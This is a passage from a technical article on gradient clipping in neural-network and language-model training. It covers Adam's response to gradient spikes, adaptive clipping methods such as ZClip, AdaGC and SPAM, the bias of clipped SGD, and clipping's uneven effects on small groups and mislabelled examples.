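Rollbacks can take a lot of time and energy. Kumar and colleagues report that spikes added 30 days and 129.3 megawatt-hours to the training of a 65-billion-parameter model in the open LLM360 family. The skipped data are a minor loss compared with the repeated steps and the staff time needed to watch the run and intervene. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a later LLM360 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 12.25 trillion tokens in batches of 9.8 million. Skipping 300 of those batches would lose only 0.02% of the data.

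### What one spike does to Adam

Because Adam adjusts to the overall scale of its gradients, clipping helps only by limiting the steps that stand out. Take one parameter whose gradient is always 1, except for a single gradient of 100. Before the spike, Adam's two averages m and v both equal 1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the spike changes them to

m = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 100 = 10.9

v = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 100² ≈ 501

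The update is proportional to m/√v, which is now 0.49 of its normal value. A gradient 100 times too large has produced a step half as long as usual. After k more steps,

m = 1 + 9.9 · 0.9ᵏ

v = 1 + 499.95 · 0.95ᵏ

The average of the gradients, m, recovers faster than the average of their squares, v. Twenty steps after the spike, m is down to 2.2 but v is still 180, so the update is 0.16 of its normal size. The update returns to 90% of normal about 150 steps after the spike. Over the recovery, the parameter moves about 90 normal steps less than it would have without the spike.

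If the spike is −100 instead, the parameter moves backwards for 22 steps, but only by a total of about 3.6 normal steps. With these settings, the main harm from a single spike is the slowdown that follows.

The default β₂ of 0.999 gives a different result. The table shows the size of the update after a spike of +100, as a multiple of its normal size.

| Steps after the spike | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.999 |
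|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 3.29 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

With β₂ = 0.999, v responds so slowly that the spike produces an update more than three times the normal size, followed by thousands of small ones. If the gradient instead jumps to 100 and stays there, updates peak at 6.6 times their normal size, compared with 1.1 times when β₂ is 0.95. This lag may explain why Wang and colleagues saw repeated loss spikes in a mixture-of-experts model at β₂ = 0.999 and fewer at 0.95.

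The calculation leaves out feedback. In a real network, an oversized update also changes later gradients, so one bad step can make training diverge.

Huang and colleagues tested whether gradient spikes do harm by setting every spiked gradient entry to zero in a 60-million-parameter model. This lowered the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so the spikes in that model did more harm than good.

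### A fixed threshold for the whole model

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, clipping the global gradient norm at 1.0 lowered the perplexity of a one-billion-parameter model from 16.13 to 15.22. It made little difference at 130 million parameters, where perplexity fell from 24.91 to 24.88.

A fixed clipping threshold can become too loose, because gradient norms often fall during training. If the normal norm has dropped to 0.1, a gradient ten times too large still passes unclipped under a threshold of 1. With β₂ = 0.95, that gradient would still reduce Adam's updates to about two-thirds of their normal size twenty steps later.

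The other weakness is that clipping uses one norm for the whole model. Suppose a model has 100 weight tensors (the matrices and vectors that hold its parameters), each with a gradient norm of 0.05. The global norm is 0.5, so clipping at 1.0 does nothing. If a fault then raises one tensor's gradient norm to 50, the global norm rises to about 50, and clipping multiplies every gradient by 0.02. The other 99 tensors' gradients shrink to a norm of 0.001, while the faulty tensor's gradient still has a norm of 1.0, 20 times its usual size.

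Under plain SGD, global clipping makes the healthy tensors lose almost an entire step. Under Adam with β₂ = 0.95, they lose only about half a normal step, because the running average keeps updating them. The faulty tensor is affected more, and its updates are still only 43% of their normal size twenty steps later. With Adam, then, the more serious problem with global clipping is that it protects the faulty tensor too little.

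### Thresholds that follow recent gradients

ZClip keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the global gradient norm. At each step it computes

z = (‖g‖ − μ) / σ

If z is at most 2.5, the gradient passes unchanged. Otherwise ZClip rescales it to length

μ + (2.5² / z) · σ

Suppose the running mean of the gradient norm is μ = 0.2, its standard deviation is σ = 0.02, and the new norm is 0.9. A fixed threshold of 1.0 would leave this gradient unclipped. ZClip calculates that the norm is z = 35 standard deviations above the mean and reduces it to 0.204. It leaves a norm of 0.25, which is exactly at its limit, unchanged, so extreme gradients end up with smaller norms than some milder ones. ZClip then updates μ and σ with the clipped norm, which prevents one spike from raising the threshold for later ones.

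Kumar and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.001, training had 12 loss spikes and a test loss of 2.90 without clipping, 6 spikes and a loss of 2.33 with a fixed threshold of 1.0, and no spikes and a loss of 2.18 with ZClip. At 0.003, the fixed-threshold run diverged. The ZClip run stayed stable and needed 18.6 billion fewer tokens to match the best fixed-threshold run, which used a learning rate of 0.0005. Both methods diverged at 0.005.

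AutoClip, an older rule that sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of all previous norms, also had no spikes at 0.001 and reached a test loss of 2.20. Most of ZClip's advantage therefore seems to come from adapting the threshold, not from its exact formula. All these runs used β₂ = 0.999, the setting at which a spike produces an oversized update, so the gain could be smaller at 0.95.

ZClip assumes that gradient norms are roughly Gaussian over short periods. Kumar and colleagues tested this on two windows of 135 steps. The early window failed a normality test and the later one narrowly passed, but windows this short can't show whether the norms have heavy tails.

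AdaGC gives each tensor its own threshold. It keeps a running average γ of the tensor's clipped gradient norm and scales down any gradient longer than 1.04γ:

γₜ = 0.99 γₜ₋₁ + 0.01 · (clipped norm at step t)

For the first 100 steps, AdaGC uses ordinary global clipping instead of its usual rule, because early gradients are large and erratic. In the example with 100 tensors, its usual rule would cut the faulty gradient to about 0.052 and leave the others unchanged.

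AdaGC's clipping threshold is only 4% above the running average of a tensor's gradient norm, so it clips far more than rare outliers. If the norm is uniformly distributed within 20% of its mean, the threshold settles at 0.97 times that mean, and about 57% of the gradients are clipped. The running average can also rise by no more than 0.04% per step. If a tensor's gradients legitimately became ten times larger, the threshold would take about 5,800 steps to catch up. In practice, AdaGC works much like normalising each tensor's gradient to a slowly changing length.

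Wang and colleagues compared how many loss spikes occurred under different clipping rules. Their mixture-of-experts models were Mixtral and ERNIE. Only the Qwen3 comparison included ZClip.

| Model | Steps | Global threshold of 1.0 | ZClip | AdaGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 9,000 | 3 | – | 0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 19,000 | 54 | 8 | 1 |
| Mixtral, 8 × 1 billion | 36,000 | 52 | – | 0 |
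| ERNIE, 10 billion | 21,000 | 2 | – | 0 |

The Qwen3 and Mixtral results are convincing, but the differences for Llama-2 and ERNIE are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3 already had QK-layernorm, so normalising the queries and keys was not enough to stop its spikes.

Preventing spikes did not always improve the model much. Average accuracy for the Llama-2 model rose from 49.7% to 51.0%. For ERNIE after 350 billion tokens, AdaGC gained 2.5 percentage points over global clipping when both used ε = 10⁻¹⁵. Using the more common ε = 10⁻⁸ for global clipping reduced that gain to 0.1 points. After a trillion tokens, the gain over this stronger baseline was 0.2 points.

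A version of AdaGC with one adaptive threshold for the whole model had one loss spike and a final loss of 2.971, compared with no spikes and 2.964 for the per-tensor version. In that test, most of the improvement came from adapting the threshold over time, and a little came from separating the tensors. When a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was trained with Muon, there were no spikes with either AdaGC or global clipping, and the accuracies differed by 0.14 points. Muon already limits the size of each update, so recipes that use it may gain less from AdaGC.

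AdaGC also failed to prevent instability in a run with low-precision attention. Small numerical errors accumulated gradually and the running averages adapted to them, so no single gradient stood out as an outlier.

### Capping entries and resetting Adam

Huang and colleagues looked for spikes in individual gradient entries during the first 1,000 training steps, defining a spike as an entry more than 50 times its own average size. Spikes appeared in every type of layer, most often in normalisation layers, and the largest were about 1,000 times the typical size. They usually coincided with small, easily missed bumps in the loss.

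Their optimiser, SPAM, changes Adam in two ways. It caps any entry whose square exceeds 5,000 times its running average v:

if g² > 5,000 v, replace g with sign(g) · √(5,000 v)

It also resets both of Adam's averages to zero every 500 steps and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

The cap is loose, because it still allows a gradient entry to reach about 71 times its typical size. It helps mainly by limiting how much a spike inflates v. With β₂ = 0.999, a spike of 1,000 times the typical size would leave Adam's updates at 3% of their normal size after 100 steps without the cap, and at 43% with it. The next reset would clear the remaining effect. However, resets keep the learning rate below its scheduled value for 150 of every 500 steps.

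SPAM reached a perplexity of 14.66 in the one-billion-parameter model, compared with 15.22 for Adam with norm clipping. At 60 million parameters, the perplexities were 30.46 and 33.33. But Wang and colleagues found that SPAM did worse than ordinary global clipping in larger models, with an average accuracy of 48.9% against 49.7% at 7 billion parameters, and 45.6% against 46.3% at 1.3 billion. They used SPAM's default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

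### Clipping singular values or entries

A faulty part can also be a few directions within one weight matrix. In *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms*, Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues (2026) replaced one or four tokens in a batch with tokens to which a trained GPT-2 model assigned extremely low probability. The few largest singular values of the model's gradient matrices rose sharply, while the rest hardly changed.

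Spectral clipping lowers every singular value above a threshold λ to λ and leaves the rest unchanged. If a gradient matrix has singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 2, norm clipping multiplies all of them by about 0.02, which gives 2, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Spectral clipping gives 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the large value comes from a bad token, norm clipping keeps that token's direction and shrinks the other directions to about 2% of their original size.

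Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this for noise concentrated in a few random directions. With a suitable threshold, the average spectrally clipped gradient keeps at least a third of the true gradient's strength in the right direction, however large the spike. Global clipping keeps at most 1% of the true gradient's strength when a spike in one direction is 100 times the threshold.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues set a separate threshold for each layer, using either a running average of its largest singular value or the 85th percentile of its last 100 values. To save time, they compute only the top ten singular values. In GPT-2 training with 124 million parameters, spectral clipping gave a lower training loss than norm clipping with SGD, Adam and Muon. With SGD, the loss was 2.6% lower after 45 minutes. Their running average includes the unclipped singular value, so one enormous spike raises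 the threshold for the following steps, but the percentile rule avoids this.

Jiang and colleagues get most of their improvement from applying spectral clipping to the optimiser's update rather than to the gradient. At 780 million parameters, this lowered AdamW's validation loss from 2.608 to 2.582 and added about 2% to the time per step. Without it, AdamW reached only 2.590 with 20% more steps. Clipping the gradient as well made almost no difference in their small-batch test, so the benefit may come more from limiting the size of updates than from filtering out noise.

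Computing singular values is costly, which is why Song and colleagues looked for a cheaper rule that acts on individual entries. Because the largest entries and the largest singular values tended to occur together in their noise samples, shrinking the entries should control both. Their rule replaces each entry g with

g · e^(−|g|/τ)

where τ sets the scale. An entry much smaller than τ barely changes, and one ten times larger than τ almost disappears. Applied to Adam's updates, the rule saved about 7% of the training tokens in small GPT-2-style models. Applied before Muon's matrix step, it saved about 2%.

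When Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, they counted nine loss spikes with every gradient entry capped at 0.001, compared with three under global norm clipping. Like a fixed cap on the norm, a fixed cap on entries doesn't adjust to typical gradient sizes, which differ between tensors and change during training.

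## Where does training settle when every step is clipped?

With a small learning rate, clipped SGD settles where the average clipped gradient is zero. If the gradient noise is asymmetric, this point is usually not a minimum of the loss, and smaller steps or longer training won't fix this.

### Fixed points

A fixed point of clipped training is a parameter setting θ at which

E[clip(g, λ)] = 0

SGD stops drifting where its average update is zero, which means E[g] = ∇f(θ) = 0 without clipping and E[clip(g)] = 0 with it. When every gradient is exact, the two conditions agree because norm clipping changes only a gradient's length. Noisy gradients differ in length, so clipping shortens some more than others and can change the direction of their average.

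Koloskova and colleagues use a one-parameter problem in which each sampled example has loss (θ + a)²/2 with probability p and θ²/2 otherwise. With a = 10 and p = 0.05, the gradient is θ + 10 for one draw in 20 and θ for the rest, so the average gradient is θ + 0.5 and the average loss is lowest at θ = −0.5.

Near the minimum, clipping at 1 reduces the rare gradient from almost 10 to 1 and leaves the common one alone. The fixed point solves

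0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · θ = 0

which gives θ = −0.053, where the true gradient is still 0.45. The same point would minimise an unclipped loss in which the rare examples made up one draw in 190 instead of one in 20.

| Rule | Settles at | True gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −0.50 | 0 |
| Clip each gradient at 1 | −0.053 | 0.45 |
| Clip each gradient at 5 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| Average 10 examples, then clip at 1 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
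| Average 100 examples, then clip at 1 | −0.50 | 0.000005 |

With batches of 100, the average gradient exceeds 1 only if at least 16 of the examples are rare, which happens in about one batch in 27,000. If the program instead clips each of the 100 gradients before averaging them, training still settles at −0.053, because averaging does not change the expected value of a clipped gradient. Koloskova and colleagues prove that private training, which must clip each example's gradient, keeps this bias at every batch size.

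For two-valued noise of this kind, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that clipped SGD converges to the shifted fixed point with probability 1 if the learning rate decays suitably. Averaging the parameters over the run does not remove the shift, because the average converges to the same point.

With symmetric noise, the minimum is still a fixed point under clipping, but there can be others. In the earlier example with noise of ±10, clipping at 1 erased a true gradient of 0.5. On the loss θ²/2, clipping erases the gradient at every θ between −9 and 9, so training wanders at random in that range instead of moving towards the minimum. Noise with plenty of small values, such as Gaussian noise, does not cause this.

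### How large the remaining gradient can be

Koloskova and colleagues prove that when the noise variance is at most σ², the gradient norm that remains is of order

min(σ, σ²/λ)

in the worst case. Their upper bound on the smallest expected gradient norm in a run of K steps adds three terms to this one. They cover random noise, the initial distance and the slowdown from clipping, and all three vanish with a suitably small learning rate and a long enough run. The first term contains neither the learning rate nor K.

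The proof of the upper bound treats low and high thresholds separately. If λ is below 4σ, training makes progress wherever the true gradient is longer than 6σ. By Markov's inequality, the noise there is longer than 3σ with probability at most 1/9, and the other steps reduce the loss enough to outweigh the steps with such noise. If λ is at least 4σ and the true gradient is shorter than λ/2, clipping acts with probability at most 4σ²/λ², and it removes an amount of order σ²/λ on average.

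For the lower bound, they adjust the two-point example to the threshold. When λ is at most 2σ, they find a loss for which every fixed point has a gradient of at least σ/12. When λ is at least 2σ, the figure is σ²/(6λ). (The paper prints the second theorem with the condition λ ≤ 2σ, evidently a slip, since its proof needs λ ≥ 2σ.)

In the example above, σ is 2.18. The formula gives 2.18 for a threshold of 1 and 0.95 for a threshold of 5, while the actual biases are 0.45 and 0.24. At a threshold of 9.5, the formula still gives 0.5, but there is no bias because no gradient at the minimum is longer than the threshold. For high thresholds, the lower bound relies on rare gradients about twice as long as λ, however large λ is. A real dataset has a fixed set of gradients, so its bias can fall faster than σ²/λ as λ rises.

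Koloskova and colleagues also ran SGD on a 100-parameter quadratic loss with skewed noise and on a small classification dataset. A smaller learning rate led to a smaller final gradient only when they didn't use clipping.

At a fixed point, the remaining gradient has the same length as the clipping bias. This bias is at most the fraction of steps that are clipped times the average length that clipping removes from them. In OPEN-1B, clipping acted on 0.16% of steps, so if it removed an average length of 1 from those steps, the bias would be at most 0.0016. When clipping acts on nearly every step, as in the small bilingual models, this limit gives little information about the size of the bias.

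These results are for SGD. If Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, changes slowly, dividing by √v rescales the average update without moving the point where it is zero, so clipped Adam has roughly the same fixed points as clipped SGD. But with β₂ = 0.95, a single gradient spike raises v sharply, so even unclipped Adam gives rare large gradients less weight than SGD does.

### Heavy tails and a fixed threshold

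Nekrasova and colleagues extend the lower bound to noise that may have infinite variance. For any fixed threshold and any α between 1 and 2, they construct a one-parameter convex loss on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least

min(R · b, LR²) / (48 · 4^α), where b = min(σ, σ^α/λ^(α−1))

R is the starting distance from the minimum, and L is the smoothness constant. At α = 2, b is the same expression Koloskova and colleagues found. The bound holds at every step, for any sequence of learning rates and any weighted average of the parameters, as long as the learning rates and weights are fixed in advance.

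On their losses, training does not settle at all. Take the noise from the two-point example, which is +9.5 with probability 0.05 and −0.5 otherwise, and a valley whose sides flatten into straight lines with slope 0.4. On the right-hand side, the stochastic gradient is 9.9 or −0.1. Clipping at 1 turns the average from 0.4 into

0.05 · 1 − 0.95 · 0.1 = −0.045

so each step takes the parameter farther from the minimum on average. The expected loss in their construction grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates. A loss that keeps curving upwards, like θ²/2, eventually has a slope steep enough to stop the drift.

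Halving the guaranteed loss gap requires raising the threshold by a factor of 2^(1/(α−1)), which is 2 for α = 2, 4 for α = 1.5 and 32 for α = 1.2. Nekrasova and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on σ, R and λ, for thresholds high enough not to clip the true gradient. At α = 1.5 the two bounds differ by a factor of about 50,000, so they establish how the bias scales but not how large it is.

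Their simulation shows the effect on θ²/2 with skewed Pareto noise of tail index 1.5. For thresholds of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4, the error fell and then levelled off, at lower values for higher thresholds. The fixed points calculated from the noise distribution are about 0.020 for the lowest threshold and 0.004 for the highest, so a threshold 40 times as high brought training only about five times closer to the minimum. With a threshold that rose with the length of the run, the error was still falling after a million gradients.

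### Between the mean and the median

Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024), in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, offer another way to describe these fixed points. The mean of a distribution is the number with the smallest average squared distance to the draws, and the median is the one with the smallest average absolute distance. A program that sees one gradient at a time can estimate the median by repeating

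m ← m + clip(g − m, λ)

The median update moves the estimate m towards each new gradient by at most λ. Replacing distance with squared distance gives a running average with constant weights, which is ordinary momentum. Plain norm clipping applies one step of the median update to each gradient, always starting from m = 0.

For one parameter, a very low threshold reduces every gradient to its sign, so training settles where positive and negative gradients are equally likely, meaning the median gradient is zero. A very high threshold leaves every gradient unchanged, so training settles where the mean gradient is zero. In the two-point example, 95% of gradients equal θ, so the median gradient is zero at θ = 0. As the threshold rises from near zero to 9.5, the fixed point moves from 0 to −0.5.

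In a model with many parameters, clipping at a very low threshold preserves only each gradient's direction. Training then settles at parameter values where the geometric median of the gradients, the point with the smallest average distance to them, is zero.

The bias therefore depends on how far apart the mean and the median are, and frequent clipping alone does not make it large. If the two-point example uses batches of 100 and a threshold of 0.01, clipping acts on 82% of batches, yet training settles at −0.497 because the batch averages are almost symmetric and their median is close to their mean. The bilingual models may also have had little clipping bias, even though clipping acted on almost every step. The studies of gradient noise in language models described earlier do not show whether they did, because they measured the noise's tails and not its asymmetry.

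### A Huber-like loss

In one dimension, we can write down the loss that clipped training minimises. In the two-point example, θ is an estimate of a value z, which is −10 for the rare examples and 0 for the others. Each example's gradient is θ − z, and clipping it at λ gives the slope of

- (θ − z)²/2 when |θ − z| ≤ λ
- λ|θ − z| − λ²/2 when |θ − z| > λ

Clipped SGD on squared error is exactly unclipped SGD on the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics that behaves like squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones. For any other convex loss in one parameter, clipping in effect continues each example's loss as a straight line once its slope reaches the clipping threshold λ.

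Per-example clipping in linear regression works the same way with any number of parameters. If x is an example's input vector and e its prediction error, the gradient is e · x. Clipping its norm at λ is the same as limiting e to between −λ/‖x‖ and λ/‖x‖, so each example has a Huber loss with its own threshold.

In general, no such loss exists. For a set of slopes to come from a loss, the derivative of the first slope with respect to the second parameter must equal the derivative of the second slope with respect to the first parameter. Take the noiseless loss (θ₁² + 4θ₂²)/2, whose gradient is (θ₁, 4θ₂). Where it is longer than 1, clipping at 1 gives

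(θ₁, 4θ₂) / √(θ₁² + 16θ₂²)

At the point (1, 1), the two derivatives are −0.23 and −0.06. They differ, so the clipped gradient is not the gradient of any function of θ₁ and θ₂.

Training still reaches the minimum in this example because there is no noise. But because such cases exist, we cannot always describe a clipped neural network as having minimised some altered loss. We can still say that every fixed point is a stationary point of a reweighted loss. If each gradient at the fixed point gets the weight min(1, λ/‖g‖) and the weights are held constant, the weighted average gradient is zero. Per-example clipping gives a weight to each example, while batch clipping gives one to each batch.

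### Quantile thresholds

Percentile thresholds like AutoClip's are also common in private training across many devices. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) analyses an idealised version that sets the threshold from the exact distribution of gradient norms at the current parameters. The threshold changes at every step to clip the same fraction h of gradients.

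They prove that the average clipped gradient differs from a shortened copy of the true gradient by at most

σ · h^(1 − 1/α)

With finite variance (α = 2), this is 0.32σ when clipping affects 10% of gradients and 0.1σ when it affects 1%. At α = 1.5, it is 0.46σ and 0.22σ. For any fixed clipping fraction h, one term in the bound on the final gradient does not shrink with the learning rate.

The two-point example shows that a percentile threshold can cause more bias than a fixed one. Suppose the threshold is the 90th percentile of the gradient norms. Near the minimum, 95% of gradients have length |θ|, so the threshold is also |θ|. Clipping then gives a rare gradient no more influence than a common one, and training settles at θ = 0, where it would settle without the rare examples. The threshold shrinks as θ approaches 0, so the rare gradients never regain their influence. The effect is extreme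 here because the common gradients are noiseless. Noise in them would keep the threshold above zero.

Clipping a steadily smaller fraction of gradients removes the bias. For finite variance, Shulgin and Richtárik let this fraction, h, fall like t^(−1/3) and the learning rate like t^(−2/3). Over 100,000 steps, h falls about 46-fold. The threshold doesn't have to rise, because gradient norms may also be falling. Halving the gradient norm takes about 64 times as many steps, compared with 16 for the best methods under the same assumptions. Shulgin's thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, reports a schedule that matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

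### Which minimum training visits

Clipping can also affect which of the many valleys in a neural network's loss training stays in, an effect Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021) studied in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*. Without clipping, a single extreme gradient can move the parameters out of any valley. If no step can be longer than b, leaving a valley takes several large steps in quick succession. The number needed is roughly the distance to the valley's edge divided by b, rounded up.

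For noise with tail index α and learning rate η, a step of that size has a probability of order η^α. After one such step, the ordinary gradient pulls the parameters back within about 1/η steps, so the next large step must come before then for training to escape. Each additional large step that a valley requires therefore multiplies the typical escape time by about η^(−(α−1)). With η = 0.001 and α = 1.5, the factor is about 32. Under some conditions on how the valleys are connected, Wang, Oh and Rhee show that as the learning rate goes to zero, training spends almost all its time in the valleys that need the most large steps to leave, and almost none in narrower ones.

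Many researchers believe that wide minima generalise better to new data, so this effect could be useful. But the theorem depends on the noise having power-law tails, and the experiments used small image classifiers with artificially heavier gradient noise. The theorem also assumes that clipping caps the whole step, after multiplication by the learning rate. With an ordinary threshold λ on the gradient, the longest step is ηλ, which shrinks with the learning rate η, so escaping any valley becomes much harder.

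### Remedies for the bias

In theory, raising the clipping threshold with the length of the run removes the bias, but how fast it must rise depends on the tails of the noise. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised method that clips only the noise, which they assume has a finite moment of order p above 2. A threshold of N^β, where N is the number of steps, preserves the long-run precision of unclipped averaging if β is between 1/(2(p − 1)) and 1/2. For p = 4 and 100,000 steps, that range runs from about 7 to 316. For infinite-variance noise with α = 1.5, the threshold N^(1/α) would be about 2,150 for the same number of steps, up to a constant.

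In the theorems, the learning rate falls as the clipping threshold rises. A training team that raised the threshold without lowering the learning rate would lose protection against a single bad gradient.

Larger batches suit language-model pretraining better because pretraining already clips the batch average. Averaging B independent examples divides the noise variance by B, so the worst-case bias falls from σ²/λ to σ²/(Bλ). With α = 1.5, however, cutting the bound tenfold takes about 100 times as many examples. When the variance is finite, larger batches also make the average more symmetric, which reduces the bias even if most batch gradients still exceed the threshold.

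The remaining approach is to clip each gradient's difference from a reference, and its success depends on the reference. Schaipp and colleagues use the running estimate m from their median update. On a simple quadratic loss with very heavy-tailed, symmetric noise, their method reached a much lower loss than clipping the gradients directly. When they trained small transformers on three language tasks, it outperformed SGD with momentum on two and matched it on the third. It did worse than ordinary clipping on one of the tasks, and it still performed worse than Adam.

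This reference does not remove the bias when the noise is asymmetric, because m estimates roughly the median. In the two-point example with λ = 1, m usually equals θ. A rare gradient raises m by 1, and the next common gradient normally returns it to θ. On average m is 0.056 above θ, so training settles at −0.056, almost exactly where it does with plain clipping.

Suvorikova and colleagues discuss a reference that estimates the mean. The program stores an earlier parameter setting θ̃, called an anchor, and an accurate estimate s of the true gradient there. At each step it computes the gradient of the same batch at both settings and uses

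s + clip(g(θ) − g(θ̃), λ)

The batch noise largely cancels in the difference, so clipping usually removes little. In the two-point example, the difference is θ − θ̃ for both common and rare examples. If s is exact and θ stays within λ of the anchor, training settles at −0.5.

The bias now depends on the error in s. Clipping the gradients used to compute s would bring the original bias back, so the program must average many unclipped gradients or use another robust estimator. In the example, an average of 10,000 unclipped gradients has a typical error of 0.02. The method also needs two gradients per step instead of one, and a new anchor whenever the parameters have moved too far for the noise to cancel. For a large language model, this would roughly double the compute needed for training, not counting the compute needed to estimate s.

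## Which examples does a clipped model learn less from?

In experiments, the examples that lose weight under per-example clipping often come from small groups, are hard to learn or have wrong labels. The batch clipping normally used in pretraining reduces the weight of individual examples much less.

### Small groups in private training

Differentially private SGD adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that under-represented groups bear most of the resulting loss of accuracy.

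One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with only 500 of the 5,851 eights in the training data and about 6,000 of each other digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the eights had a norm of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits.

Without clipping or noise, the model classified 97% of eights correctly. Clipping alone lowered this to 93%, as did noise alone, but the two together lowered it to 77%. Accuracy on twos fell only from 99% to 98%.

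Clipping and noise together do so much harm because clipping shortens the eights' long gradients, which are their main protection against noise. A batch of 256 images contains two or three eights and about 28 of each common digit. With a clipping threshold of 1, the eights add at most about 2.3 to the summed gradient, while a common digit can add 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, so it affects the eights far more.

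Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a small next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, clipping each user's update and adding noise. Its overall accuracy was above 18%, close to the 18.3% of an ordinary model. But it used fewer different words, and it was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. These differences weren't visible in the overall accuracy because popular words account for most correct predictions.

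According to Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that even an over-represented group can lose more accuracy than other groups if its gradients are longer. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that when the learning problem is difficult, most long gradients come from hard examples and a higher clipping threshold helps.

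Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, studied clipping without noise, again on MNIST with few eights. Per-example clipping changes both the length and the direction of the batch average. A model trained with only the change in length classified 93.5% of eights correctly, while one trained with only the change in direction classified 84.1% correctly. The change in length affects every example in the batch equally, but the change in direction gives more weight to examples with shorter gradients.

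They therefore proposed scaling down all the gradients in a batch by the same factor and clipping only those above a high limit. They tested this on a model that classifies faces by gender from photographs, a minority of which show people with glasses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Not private | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary private SGD | 86.5 | 74.0 |
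| Private, with common scaling | 94.2 | 84.5 |

De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) suggested that unequal effects arise mainly when researchers reuse settings tuned for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each. Tuning the private model directly did not reliably remove the inequality, though it could improve the balance between accuracy and fairness. They also found that the common-scaling method may be too sensitive to its settings to be a robust solution.

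### Wrong labels

A mislabelled example also tends to have a long gradient, because a model that has learned the general pattern gives the wrong label a low probability. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) nevertheless proved, in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, that clipping is not in general a good defence against wrong labels.

Take a linear classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. It gives the label y of an input x the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y θ·x. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its gradient is

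−(1 − p) · y x

This has length (1 − p)‖x‖, so clipping at λ limits the factor 1 − p to c = λ/‖x‖. If c is below 1, the clipped gradient is the exact gradient of a different loss:

- −log p when 1 − p ≤ c
- −cz − log(1 − c) + c log((1 − c)/c) when 1 − p > c

This is a Huberised cross-entropy, the counterpart of the Huber loss that clipping produces from squared error. Its second part is linear in z, so a mislabelled example there still contributes a gradient of magnitude c with respect to the score, however strongly the other data contradict its label. Menon and colleagues show that for any threshold there is a linearly separable dataset on which randomly flipped labels make the best classifier under this kind of loss no better than guessing.

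Their remedy is to cap the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability p. For −log p that derivative is −1/p, and limiting its size to τ gives the partially Huberised loss:

- −log p when p > 1/τ
- 1 + log τ − τp when p ≤ 1/τ

The loss is now bounded, and with τ = 10 it never exceeds 3.3. The table shows the size of one example's gradient with respect to the score z under each loss.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Clipped, c = 0.5 | Partially Huberised, τ = 10 |
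|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The partially Huberised loss nearly ignores an example if the model gives its label a very low probability. This helps if the label is wrong, but a rare example with a correct label can also get a low probability early in training. The problem would be severe in language modelling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about 0.00002, so τ = 10 would shrink every token's gradient about 5,000-fold.

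Menon and colleagues tested the losses on image classifiers after randomly corrupting some of the training labels. Ordinary clipping was batch clipping with a threshold of 0.1. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | With batch clipping | Partially Huberised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
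| 20% | 72.4 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| 40% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 83.6 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 72.2 |

Some of clipping's poor performance may come from the low threshold. On CIFAR-100, clipping lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8% even with correct labels, so it may have made training too slow.

The partially Huberised loss improved accuracy less in a later comparison. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.9% accuracy with cross-entropy and 74.1% with the partially Huberised loss on CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped. The paper's own method, which caps the norm of the model's output scores, reached 84.4%.

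Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* that no fixed clipping threshold τ suits all of training, because the gradients from correct and wrong labels change in size. Their method uses the current losses to estimate how much the wrong labels contribute to the gradient, and adjusts τ at every step. Across five kinds of label noise on CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 74.0%, compared with 60.4% for a fixed threshold.

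### Higher accuracy with a higher loss

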